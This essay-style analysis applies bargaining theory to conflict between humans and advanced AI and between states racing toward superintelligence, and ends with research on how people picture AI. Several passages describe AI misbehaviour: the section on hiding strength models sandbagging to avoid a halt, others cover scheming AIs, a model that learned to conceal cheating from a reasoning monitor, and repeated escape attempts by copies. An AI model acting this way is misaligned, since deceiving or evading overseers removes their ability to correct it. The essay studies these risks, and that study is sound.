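This argument is weaker than the one about shifting power. Fearon doubts that coordination problems alone would keep two states from agreeing, because the states could talk to each other. Humans and AIs could also talk, and they could deliberately create focal points. Goldstein mentions the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 suggestion that governments publish "price lists" for attacks. Such a list could match each human city to a group of computers.

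### What changes when the gap is larger

Goldstein leaves out machines dramatically stronger than humans. He compares a conflict with them to people stepping on anthills, where the stronger side loses so little that strategic models no longer apply. Fearon's formula still gives an upper limit on what humans can get in such a conflict. If A is the AI, that limit is 1 − *p* + c_A, which was 0.25 in the example above. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 0.999 and its cost of fighting falls to 0.001, the limit falls to 0.002.

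War may become less likely as AI's advantage over humans grows. Both sides would find it easier to agree on who would win, and humans who were sure to lose would accept almost any terms. Goldstein's case for a high risk of war therefore doesn't apply to a far stronger AI, but the lower risk wouldn't leave humans better off.

His proposal to limit how fast AI improves has a related weakness. By Powell's test, slower change makes war less likely because power shifts less in each period. But many small shifts can weaken humans as much as one large one, and at each stage humans may accept slightly worse terms rather than fight. Slower progress helps more if people use the extra time to make AI trustworthy, or stop improving it before they lose their leverage.

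The risk of war is probably highest during the transition, while humans could still win but expect to lose that ability soon. Goldstein describes human-level power as a wide "middle" range of AI capabilities. If machines passed through that range in months, people might have too little time to find out how strong the machines were, let alone negotiate with them.

### Why a capable AI might hide its strength

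An AI may also have a reason to conceal how strong it is. Suppose humans would halt any AI that they knew to be highly capable. Such an AI could then gain by doing badly on tests. Let *V* be how much it values continuing, and η the probability that testers detect the deception. Mohseni shows that every highly capable AI will hide its ability if hiding costs it less than

(1 − η)*V*.

If *V* is 100 and testers detect 30 percent of deceptions, an AI benefits from hiding its ability if the drawbacks of doing so amount to less than 70. The result also requires highly capable AIs to be fairly rare. If they were common, humans would have reason to halt even AIs that did badly on the tests.

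In this model, an aligned AI also hides its ability if it wants to continue, for example because it expects to do people a great deal of good. Testers then can't tell from the results which AIs are highly capable, and catching an AI in the deception is no evidence that it is hostile. Mohseni cites experiments in which researchers got language models to underperform deliberately on capability tests. The experiments show that models can do this, but not that they would do it on their own to avoid a halt.

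The result depends on how much an AI values continuing and how much it minds deceiving people, and developers may be able to influence both. An AI that strongly minded deceiving people would show its real ability, and so would one that accepted a halt whenever people wanted it. Mohseni also recommends that the decision to halt not depend on capability alone. If an AI could continue by showing that it was safe, it would have less reason to hide its ability in a test.

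### Legal rights for AIs

Promises are easier to trust when both sides would lose something by breaking them. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib propose that AIs should have the right to make contracts and own property. Without these rights, an AI has little to gain from peace, because people can take whatever it earns. Having them would let the two sides trade repeatedly, so a side that cheated would lose the profits from later trades. An AI could also sue a company that broke a promise to pay it.

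The proposal suits AIs that still need something from humans. Mohseni says that Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable AIs, which "may simply not need anything from humans". Mohseni adds that a law binds a stronger AI only if somebody can enforce it. If another AI enforces the law, humans depend on how much that AI cares about them. If developers build the constraint into the AI itself, the constraint is a form of alignment.

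Property rights could also speed up the shift in power, because an AI that can own things can buy the robots and power stations it needs to become independent. A legislature could restrict these purchases, but the restrictions would make peace less valuable to the AI and would become harder to enforce as the AI grew stronger.

### Deals with early AIs

People may do better to bargain with AIs that are not yet strong. In *Making Deals with Early Schemers* (2025), Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris consider AIs that secretly have goals of their own but little chance of taking over. Developers may soon replace such an AI with a model that has different goals, so it might agree to reveal its aims, or to do useful safety research, in return for a later payment.

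Suppose the AI has a 2 percent chance of seizing everything, and people offer it 5 percent of everything if it gives up the attempt. If twice as many resources are worth twice as much to it, it should accept as long as it thinks people are more than 40 percent likely to keep their promise, because 40 percent of 5 is 2.

The AI has good reasons to doubt that humans will keep their promises. Developers control nearly everything it sees and often test it with invented situations, so a genuine offer may look like another test. Once the AI has revealed its aims, people could use the information and give it nothing in return. Lukas Finnveden suggests in *Being Honest with AIs* (2025) that companies commit to telling AIs the truth in certain situations. If a company kept to this policy for years, it would have a reputation to protect, and later AIs could learn how it had treated earlier ones.

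People also need to know that the AI has kept its side of the bargain. If they can't yet judge its research, they can postpone payment until they can, but then the AI has to trust them for longer. Paying for confessions could also encourage an AI to confess to hostile aims it doesn't have.

A deal with an early AI, even if both sides keep it, doesn't bind the far stronger models that come later. It protects people from those models only if they use the early AI's help to make its successors safe. Mohseni concludes that humans should create ways to bind AI to future terms while they can still halt its development. Any later arrangement will reflect the AI's greater bargaining power, and the AI may be able to outwit whoever enforces it.

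### Inspecting an AI's reasoning

People can copy an AI, run it in invented situations and examine its internal workings, which governments can't do to each other. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* describes how advanced AIs might use similar methods to trust one another. Each could make a copy of itself, and the copies could inspect each other and report back only what a deal required. An AI could then prove that it could break into a power grid without revealing how. Two AIs could also build a successor whose goal was to carry out their treaty.

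Clifton writes mainly about conflict among AIs, and humans could only partly use these methods. They would have to understand what they were inspecting, or trust another AI to understand it for them. Reading the reasoning that a model writes down before it acts is easier but less reliable. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for writing down plans to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model stopped revealing its plans but kept cheating.

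An AI could not inspect human minds in return, so it would have to rely on people's laws and reputations. Clifton also warns that early AIs may be able to start destructive conflicts before they can prove their intentions. Designing a more transparent successor may take time, and an AI competing with rivals might not be willing to wait.

Even perfectly credible commitments can cause wars. If humans commit to fighting unless they get at least half of a prize, and the AI commits to fighting unless it gets at least three quarters, war is certain. Clifton suggests that each side make its commitments conditional, so that if their demands are incompatible, they bargain again before anyone fights. He also notes that some parties may make more threats when threats become more credible.

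### Deterring something that can be copied

A chess program avoids losing its queen because the loss would make it less likely to win, not because it fears the loss. Similarly, a threat can deter an AI that doesn't fear death, as long as carrying out the threat would set back the AI's goals. But an AI might be indifferent to its own deletion if it expected other copies to achieve those goals.

An AI with many copies also loses little when one of them fails. Suppose each attempt to escape human control has a 1 percent chance of success, and the AI loses one copy out of millions each time an attempt fails. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is about 95 percent. If people instead shut down every copy after the first failure, the AI gets only one attempt, with a 1 percent chance of success.

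The threat of a shutdown works only if people can detect the failure and find every copy of the AI. They would also have to be willing to carry it out, even though hospitals and power companies might depend on the AI. An AI that knew how much people would suffer from a shutdown might not believe they would do it.

The two-period example has the same difficulty. In the second period, humans might threaten to fight unless the AI leaves them a share of 0.2. Fighting is worth −0.15 to them, so they will back down if the AI offers nothing. If they could bind themselves to carry out the threat, the AI would give them the 0.2, because it would keep 0.8 and a war is worth only 0.75 to it. An automatic weapon might bind them, but it could go off by mistake, and a capable AI might disable it.

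Even when commitment of this kind works, humans could never get more than 0.25 from it, which is too little to make waiting better than an early attack. Many existing weapons would also be useless against an AI. Goldstein points out, for example, that biological and chemical weapons may have no effect on computers.

People could instead threaten to withhold something the AI wants. An AI that expects payment for good behaviour may behave well to avoid losing it, and people could cancel the payment to all copies without destroying anything. People would lose little by carrying out this threat, so it is easier to believe. But it works only while they control something the AI wants and can't take for itself.

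### Bargaining with a party that reads us better

An AI would have an advantage in negotiations if it predicted people better than they predicted it, even if neither side were stronger. In Fearon's example, two people bargain over $100, and each will accept any amount above $30. If only one of them knows both limits, that person can offer $31 and keep $69. The other can't safely hold out for more, because asking for too much might start a fight.

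People would also find it hard to bluff. But an AI that could see through their bluffs could recognise a promise they would keep or a threat they would carry out, so honest people would have less need to prove their sincerity in other ways. People would still find it hard to tell whether the AI was sincere.

Humans could at least choose how to negotiate. In the persuasion experiments, the AI's lead over coached debaters disappeared when it had to write short messages at human speed. Negotiators could insist on written offers, take weeks to reply and consult AI advisers made by someone else. They could also leave the final decision to a legislature. Schelling observed that negotiators can benefit from having no authority to make concessions, because the other side then gains nothing by pressing them.

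Slow procedures would reduce the AI's advantage in persuasion, but they would not improve what people could expect without a deal. If the AI were growing stronger, every week people took to consider an offer would make the next offer worse.

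## Would deterrence between states survive superintelligence?

Nuclear weapons let a weak state hold off a much stronger one. Some writers on AI expect superintelligence to end that protection, so that the first state to build it could dominate the rest. Rivals who believe this have a reason to stop any state that is close to building it.

### What nuclear deterrence needs

In most wars before 1945, an army had to defeat the opposing army before it could inflict the worst harm on the civilians behind it. Schelling pointed out that nuclear weapons remove that step, because a side that is losing on the battlefield can still destroy the other's cities. James Fearon, whose 1995 model explains war as a failure of bargaining, builds on this in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research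 organisation RAND. North Korea has 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally, but North Korea's nuclear weapons now prevent any of its enemies from invading it safely.

Fearon compares war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the bigger and stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, where each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A side that cares more about the outcome can outbid one with more tanks.

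For deterrence to work, enough of the defender's weapons must survive a surprise attack to strike back, which strategists call a *second-strike capability*. That is why nuclear powers put missiles on submarines and on trucks that can move and hide. The attacker must also believe that the defender might retaliate, though the belief needn't be strong. If an attack would gain something worth 1 and retaliation would do 100 worth of damage, the attacker should expect a net loss whenever the chance of retaliation is above 1 percent.

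The defender also has to know whom to strike. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, thinks no state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously. Cyberattacks and sabotage are easier to hide or deny, so threats of punishment deter them less well.

### Disarming a nuclear power

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how advanced AI might undo a second-strike capability by detecting submarines at sea, tracking mobile launchers on land, or greatly improving missile defence.

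An attacker who wants to escape retaliation has to find and destroy nearly all of the other side's weapons. Suppose a country has 100 hidden weapons and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the attempts are independent, the attacker has only a 37 percent chance of destroying them all (0.99¹⁰⁰). To raise that to 99 percent, it would need a 99.99 percent chance against each weapon.

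Fearon doubts that an attacker could be confident of odds like these, even with a superintelligence. The attack would depend on thousands of sensors, missiles, programs and people all working as planned, and nobody could rehearse it. A superintelligence could simulate the attack, but it would have little real data to check the simulation against. Fearon also cites Edward Geist, who argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that combining signals from many sensors may be computationally intractable, and that decoys can make the problem as hard as the defender likes. If submarines became visible at sea, the United States could keep some in Lake Superior and Russia could keep some in Lake Baikal, where enemy submarine hunters could not reach them.

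The better objection is that an attacker can't rehearse the strike, since this would be true of a smarter attacker too. Computational intractability matters less when an approximate solution is good enough, but here a solution that missed even one submarine would fail. Deterrence is less likely to survive for countries with few weapons at sea. Britain, for example, normally has only one nuclear-armed submarine on patrol at a time, so an attacker would have far less to find.

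Missile defence has a similar problem with small failure rates, and the attacker can choose how to get around it. Fearon mentions missiles that change course at random, large numbers of decoys, and delivery by routes other than the air. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

Defences and first strikes are more dangerous in combination. If a first strike destroys 95 percent of an enemy's 100 weapons, five survive on average. If a defence stops 90 percent of 100 launched weapons, ten get through. With both, an average of half a weapon gets through, though there is still a 39 percent chance that at least one does. Few leaders would start a war on those odds, but a leader who expected to be attacked anyway might. Fearon recognises this danger and expects states to respond to improvements in AI by adding and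 hiding weapons, but he warns that such an arms race would be costly and risky.

Disabling the command system is different because all the weapons may depend on it. One undiscovered flaw could disable 100 missiles as easily as one, so the calculations above would no longer favor the defender. Fearon proposes disconnecting these systems more strictly from outside networks and using encryption with codes printed on paper. He adds that a cyberattack on communications would work only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the defender recovered. That seems right, but he assumes that defenders can find and close the important gaps. KataGo's developers failed to do this, although a command system is much simpler to restrict than a neural network.

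A machine might also manipulate the people who operate the weapons. Fearon admits he doesn't know what a state could do about an AI that could brainwash its officers or leaders, though the state might then have bigger worries than nuclear weapons. In the persuasion experiments, the AI's effect fell far short of brainwashing, and most of it wore off within months.

He objects more generally to debates in which AI may have any ability that the laws of physics allow. In such debates, someone responds to every countermeasure by imagining a machine that can defeat it. Yudkowsky and Soares's chess comparison has the same problem.

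Fearon's argument is strong when applied to a large nuclear power that has time to adapt. Attackers would also need time, since sensors and interceptors have to be manufactured, however quickly a machine designs them. His argument is less convincing if an attacker gains a sudden lead and the defender doesn't notice until the equipment is in place.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to act before any rival achieves dominance through AI. They call their proposal *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM. A state that saw a rival seeking dominance would sabotage its AI project, by cyberattack if possible and by bombing data centres if necessary. Since every major power would know this, none would try.

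Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of making a rival's AI project fail. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is too favourable to MAIM, because Iran has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with and the likely targets of AI sabotage do.

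The threat works only if each side can see how far the other has got. *Superintelligence Strategy* relies mostly on tracking chips, computing power and data centres, which are hard to hide. Jason Ross Arnold replies in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that better algorithms may matter as much as hardware. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a strong model that had cost far less to develop than its American competitors. Arnold adds that a breakthrough could be complete before spies reported it, that at least a dozen American laboratories develop frontier models, and that spying to monitor a project looks much like spying to copy it.

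High stakes also make false alarms more likely to end in attacks. If a state would lose 100 units of value from a rival's dominance and 10 from sabotaging the rival's project, it gains on average by attacking any project with more than a 10 percent chance of leading to dominance. About nine in ten of the projects it attacked near that threshold would not have led to dominance.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous, but say that this is true of any race to superintelligence and that MAIM at least gives states a reason to accept inspections. This is a fair answer to critics who blame MAIM for the danger, but it doesn't make the threat an effective deterrent, because a government that might be sabotaged even if it holds back has less reason to hold back.

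Sabotage must also succeed often enough to matter. Hendrycks and Khoja think it would for now, because frontier AI needs enormous data centres that give off too much heat to bury easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. They report an objection from Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND that the threat of sabotage might still not deter anyone. A state that stops its own project loses about as much as it would if a rival sabotaged it, so it may as well carry on.

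The force of this objection depends on how much a state loses if its attempt fails. Say superintelligence is worth 100 to a state and the attempt uses resources worth 5. The attempt is worthwhile unless sabotage has at least a 95 percent chance of succeeding. If a state caught racing also faced penalties worth 20, such as a chip embargo, a chance of about 79 percent would be enough to deter it. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping every project. A state that has to protect its data centres has less to spend on research, and may choose slower methods that alarm its rivals less. These effects are plausible, but they would delay superintelligence rather than prevent it.

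Critics also say that nobody knows which act would trigger sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja name one, an *intelligence recursion*, meaning AI research with no human involvement. David Abecassis objects that a recursion might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for rivals to respond. They answer that in most projections this takes months or years, and that states could agree on earlier limits if inspections made them enforceable.

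They add that a red line can be vague and still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. But countries have no ordinary reason to attack the American power grid, so they can easily avoid doing it. AI companies, by contrast, automate more of their research every year because it saves money, and they could cross a vague line without making any single decision to cross it. Mueller points out that precise lines have a drawback too, since an opponent can safely go right up to them.

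The weakest premise is that escalation would stop at sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend starting with mild interference and making threats and limits clear through regular talks. They would also put data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Rehman and his colleagues call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say these threats are self-defence rather than aggression, because the bid for dominance came first. Each government would probably believe the other was the aggressor. Arnold describes how fear could then reinforce itself, with each side attacking because it expects the other to.

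MAIM is also in tension with nuclear deterrence. Mueller thinks that crippling the American AI industry by force would take a large attack, which American nuclear and conventional forces do much to discourage, and that much the same is true of China. Smaller, deniable attacks are safer for the attacker but may not do enough damage. So as long as nuclear deterrence works, it protects AI projects from the attacks most likely to stop them. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't require anyone to know who carried out an attack. That may be true of the threat, but a state needs to know who attacked it to keep its response limited, because if it guesses wrong it could retaliate against an uninvolved country.

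### Attacking before it is too late

Oscar Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* (September 2025) uses Fearon's model to argue that the years before superintelligence are especially dangerous. Satellites can show the size of a data centre but not which algorithms it runs, and companies may keep their best models secret for longer, so rivals could disagree about who is ahead. Delaney considers the commitment problem worse. A state that gained a decisive strategic advantage could break any earlier promise, because by definition no other country could then restrain it.

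Delaney thinks other countries could tolerate a rival's superintelligence if the rival could guarantee to share the wealth and leave them alone. That would be far better for them than risking nuclear war. Without such a guarantee, they may prefer to attack while they can.

He estimates that a state which alone develops superintelligence has a better than 50 percent chance of gaining a decisive advantage. A commenter who had studied the question for some time put the chance below 10 percent, mainly because second-strike forces are so hard to defeat. This difference could determine whether an attack makes sense. Suppose that domination by a rival would be half as bad as nuclear war, that the rival will otherwise get superintelligence first, and that an attack would certainly stop it. With a 50 percent chance of a decisive advantage, an attack is worthwhile if it has less than a 25 percent chance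 of starting a nuclear war. With a 10 percent chance, that limit falls to 5 percent. Both limits would be lower if the attack only delayed the rival, as most sabotage would.

Leaders' beliefs matter more here than the facts. Mueller notes that Japan's leaders went to war with the United States in 1941 out of strategic desperation, and that Chinese leaders who expected to lose the AI race decisively might feel something similar. Or they might not care who finishes first. China could let American companies do the expensive pioneering, then copy the results and try to make better use of them. In that case, an attack would destroy the work it hoped to copy. Another of Delaney's commenters expects AI to look like a harmless commercial product for most of its development, so rivals never see a moment that seems to call for war.

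In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows what rivals can do, and that a quick, open race would shorten it. Brundage thinks speed makes companies and governments careless about safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on the race being open, but states that fear a decisive loss have strong reasons for secrecy. Powell's point that rapid shifts in power make war more likely also counts against her argument.

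Delaney hopes for better ways to make promises credible, such as reliable lie detection for leaders, or AI systems that refuse to help their own government disempower other countries. Such AI systems would solve more of the problem than lie detection, because a leader who makes a sincere promise can still change his mind later. But other countries would have to verify that the AI would refuse, and that nobody had kept a copy that wouldn't.

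### How large a lead each outcome needs

Ending nuclear deterrence altogether would take something close to a difference in kind, meaning that the attacker would win whatever the defender did, even if the defender hid its weapons better or found new ways to deliver them. Being much better at finding submarines isn't enough if the defender can keep adapting. But the attacker wouldn't need ideas beyond human understanding. An ordinary machine that found one fatal flaw in a command system might be enough.

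A large lead is enough to defeat countries without nuclear weapons. Fearon notes that drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and he expects states that use AI well to gain similar advantages. They might even take territory from a nuclear power that cared too little about the land to risk nuclear war over it. Most countries have no nuclear weapons and would have to rely on allies, so his conclusion is more reassuring for the United States and China than for the rest of the world.

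The expectation of a decisive lead is enough to prompt sabotage or preventive war. If Fearon is right, such attacks would be mistakes, but they could still happen. He worries most about individuals and small groups using AI to make biological or chemical weapons, a danger that doesn't depend on any state having a lead.

His argument also concerns states that control their AI, and he says he has no considered view on machines with aims of their own. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a state whose AI is recursively improving itself might lose control of the result, which gives even its allies a reason to object. Nuclear threats might not deter a machine that had escaped its makers' control, because it would have no cities to lose.

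### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Governments have begun to discuss these dangers, though they mostly focus on accidents. On 20 September 2026, the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Chinese officials in New York and proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents. The proposal left out American controls on chip exports, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Less than a week later, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both governments announced a communication channel for incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits.

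The White House called its AI dialogue with China the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese version calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The American name is misleading to readers who know Bostrom's definition, because Donald Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general. The name therefore isn't evidence that either government expects machines far beyond the human range.

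The announcement gave no starting date for the channel and didn't settle which incidents count or what each side must disclose, as the Greek outlet InfoCom noted in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Experts who spoke to the broadcaster VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested incidents that might count. Paul Triolo expected warnings when an AI agent breaks into computers in either country, as agents built on OpenAI's models had recently done to the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Kyle Chan gave the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo added that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents.

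Such a channel could prevent a war that starts from a misunderstanding. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese military network by accident, Beijing might mistake the intrusion for the start of an attack, and a quick explanation could help if Beijing believed it. The channel does much less to solve the commitment problem, because neither side has promised to limit its research or the use of any lead it gains.

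The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that might hold AI back, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account reports Xi's more general appeal to keep AI under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

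Such a rule guards against a machine starting a war by itself, but compliance would be hard to check. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in Kreps and colleagues' collection that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so an inspector would have to examine a state's military and commercial secrets to tell them apart. They propose that leading states and companies agree on visible differences between the two, such as separate hardware for military systems. The rule as Bessent described it would also allow a human to approve whatever the machine recommends.

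Both governments are still competing. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its limits on advanced chips, including those that Chinese users rent in data centres abroad. China threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent told an interviewer that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. Like sabotage, chip controls slow a rival down, but they are open and carry much less risk of war.

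Neither government has publicly adopted MAIM or threatened to attack the other's laboratories over the pace of research. That fits the view that leaders don't expect a decisive advantage soon, but it also fits secret preparations for sabotage, which a government would have little reason to announce. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

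## How do these pictures of superintelligence shape beliefs about AI risk?

No government has dealt with a superintelligence, so people judge the danger partly by comparing it with something they know. Two ministers could read the same test results and still disagree, because one who thinks of AI as a new kind of electricity will probably want safety standards, while one who thinks of it as a rival species may want a ban.

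### Ants, species, gods, geniuses and electricity

Five comparisons are common, and each encourages different assumptions.

| Superintelligence as | Control | Trade | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| a human among ants | It ignores our rules | We have nothing it wants | It barely notices |
| a new species | We can contain it only while it is weak | It competes with us for land and energy | It works early or not at all |
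| a god | We can only ask | It already has everything | Hopeless |
| a country of geniuses | Laws, treaties and spying may work | Both sides can gain | Deterrence may work |
| electricity | Engineers and regulators handle it | There is nobody to trade with | There is nobody to fight except its owners |

In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport quotes Yudkowsky's version of the ant comparison, in which people who build a skyscraper on an ant heap aren't trying to kill the ants. The comparison depends on three assumptions: that the machine is far more intelligent than us, that it doesn't care about us, and that we have nothing to offer it. The first can be true without the other two. Dog owners are far more intelligent than their dogs and still pay for vets, and Grace pointed out that ants could do useful work for us if we could talk to them.

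Comparing AI to a god can reassure people as easily as it frightens them, since many believers expect their god to be wise and kind. The comparison also hides what an AI depends on. An AI needs chips, for example, so a chip manufacturer has leverage over it that nobody has over a god.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei describes powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". People who think of AI this way can apply what they know about foreign powers to it. But they may forget that a real country can't double its population overnight and has cities that an enemy can threaten.

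Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity at the start of *AI as Normal Technology*. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, argues that the most urgent disputes over AI policy depend on whether AI is normal in their sense, like electricity, the car and the internet. The comparison fits AI's slow spread through the economy better than it fits AI agents, which, unlike electricity, may plan ways around safeguards.

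Anyone who accepts one of these comparisons also accepts several assumptions, including how capable the machine is, what it wants and whether it needs us. But something can be hard to control without being intelligent. Governments failed to contain the virus that causes Covid-19, for example.

### What the public compares AI to

Most people don't use the comparisons that dominate the debate about superintelligence. For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues asked roughly 1,000 Americans a month to complete the sentence "AI is like…", in 12 of the months between May 2023 and August 2024. They sorted most of the 11,790 usable answers into 20 groups. The most common comparisons were to a tool and a brain, at 10 percent each, and a search engine, at 9 percent. Only 2 percent compared AI to a plant, an ecosystem or another life form, and 1 percent to a god. But the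 question was about how AI works, so people were probably thinking of chatbots rather than future machines.

People who compared AI to a god trusted it more and were more willing to use it, while those who compared it to a thief trusted it less. But these comparisons explained little of the variation in either attitude. Age, sex, race, survey date and frequency of AI use together accounted for 12 percent of the variation in trust, and the 20 kinds of comparison accounted for another 3 percent. The comparisons accounted for 2 percent of the variation in willingness to use AI. Scores for how warm, competent and human-like each answer sounded added 6 percent for trust and 5 percent for willingness.

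Cheng and colleagues say their data can't establish cause. Someone may trust AI because it seems all-knowing, or may call it a god because it has given them good answers. Trusting a chatbot is also different from thinking a superintelligence would be safe.

### Tool or agent?

Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those he emailed, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* The experts rated their agreement with nine statements, and some of their answers were correlated.

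Experts who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that we could always turn them off and that people overstate the risk of catastrophe. Field calls this the "AI as controllable tool" view. Experts who expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control tended to think that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. Field calls this the "AI as uncontrollable agent" view, in which future AI is more like a species than a tool.

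Field's survey found clusters of beliefs, but the experts don't divide neatly into two groups. 43 percent agreed with the "tool" statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77 percent agreed with the "agent" statement that technical researchers should be concerned about them. If everyone answered both questions, at least 20 percent agreed with both. Field counted two beliefs as linked when their correlation was at least 0.25, a level at which one belief accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in the other (0.25²).

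Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that their worldview and that of people who expect superintelligence are each a "tight bundle" of assumptions, vocabulary and ways of reading evidence, which makes a middle position hard to hold. Field's results suggest that many experts still mix the two. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves allow that a reader could accept their argument about the economy and reject their argument about safety.

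Experts who knew more about safety research were less likely to see AI as a controllable tool. *Scalable oversight* is the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the experts familiar with it, 15 percent thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. But people who already worry about AI probably read more about its dangers. About 9 percent of the respondents were safety researchers, mostly from a single fellowship programme, and they could account for part of the difference.

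Field also randomly assigned each expert one of four texts to read. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. None of the texts changed the experts' beliefs by a statistically significant amount. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per text, so Field could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Neither view depends on how much more intelligent than us a machine could be. A tool could be vastly more intelligent than its owner, and an agent that resists being turned off could be less intelligent than a person.

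### Eight weeks of argument

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2024, describes a project in which forecasters and experts who disagreed sharply about AI had much longer to persuade one another. It took place in April and May 2023, with eleven participants who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

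| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

*Powerful AI* meant AI that outperforms people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains. Both groups therefore expected machines to overtake people at most mental work this century, but their final estimates of the probability of catastrophe still differed by a factor of more than 160.

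The two groups started from different precedents. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. For example, large mammals died out on most continents after humans spread across the world. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. Neither precedent closely matches superintelligence. Humans hunted those mammals and took over their habitats, so that history applies best to a machine that competes with us for something. Slow change in the past is weak evidence about a technology that nobody has built.

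The project can't show that these starting points caused the forecasts, because people may choose the precedent that suits what they already believe. The organisers also picked participants who disagreed strongly, so the gap is weak evidence about experts in general.

The groups also differed in what would change their minds. The concerned group gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. The sceptics wanted demonstrations, such as an independent evaluator finding that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. But even the answer to one of the best questions they found that could be settled by 2030 was expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap between them.

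### Can a text change these beliefs?

Psychologists have some evidence that metaphors can change opinions. Cheng and colleagues cite experiments in which people who read about crime described as a virus favoured rehabilitation more than people who read about it described as a beast. But the linguist Gerard Steen and colleagues followed up this work in 2014 and found that the metaphor made no difference.

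*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as an existential risk. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, people shown headlines about existential risk rated AI's capability to cause existential harm higher than people shown no headlines. The difference on a five-point scale was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, it was 0.31 points, which was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. So warnings can change beliefs slightly, at least straight away. But the headlines also claimed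 that AI was dangerous, so the effect might have nothing to do with how people pictured AI.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 815 Americans, most of whom read neutral articles about either language models or recommendation systems. The researchers varied the wording of the articles but kept the content the same. One version stated that nobody fully understands how the models "think" and make decisions, and the other that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them.

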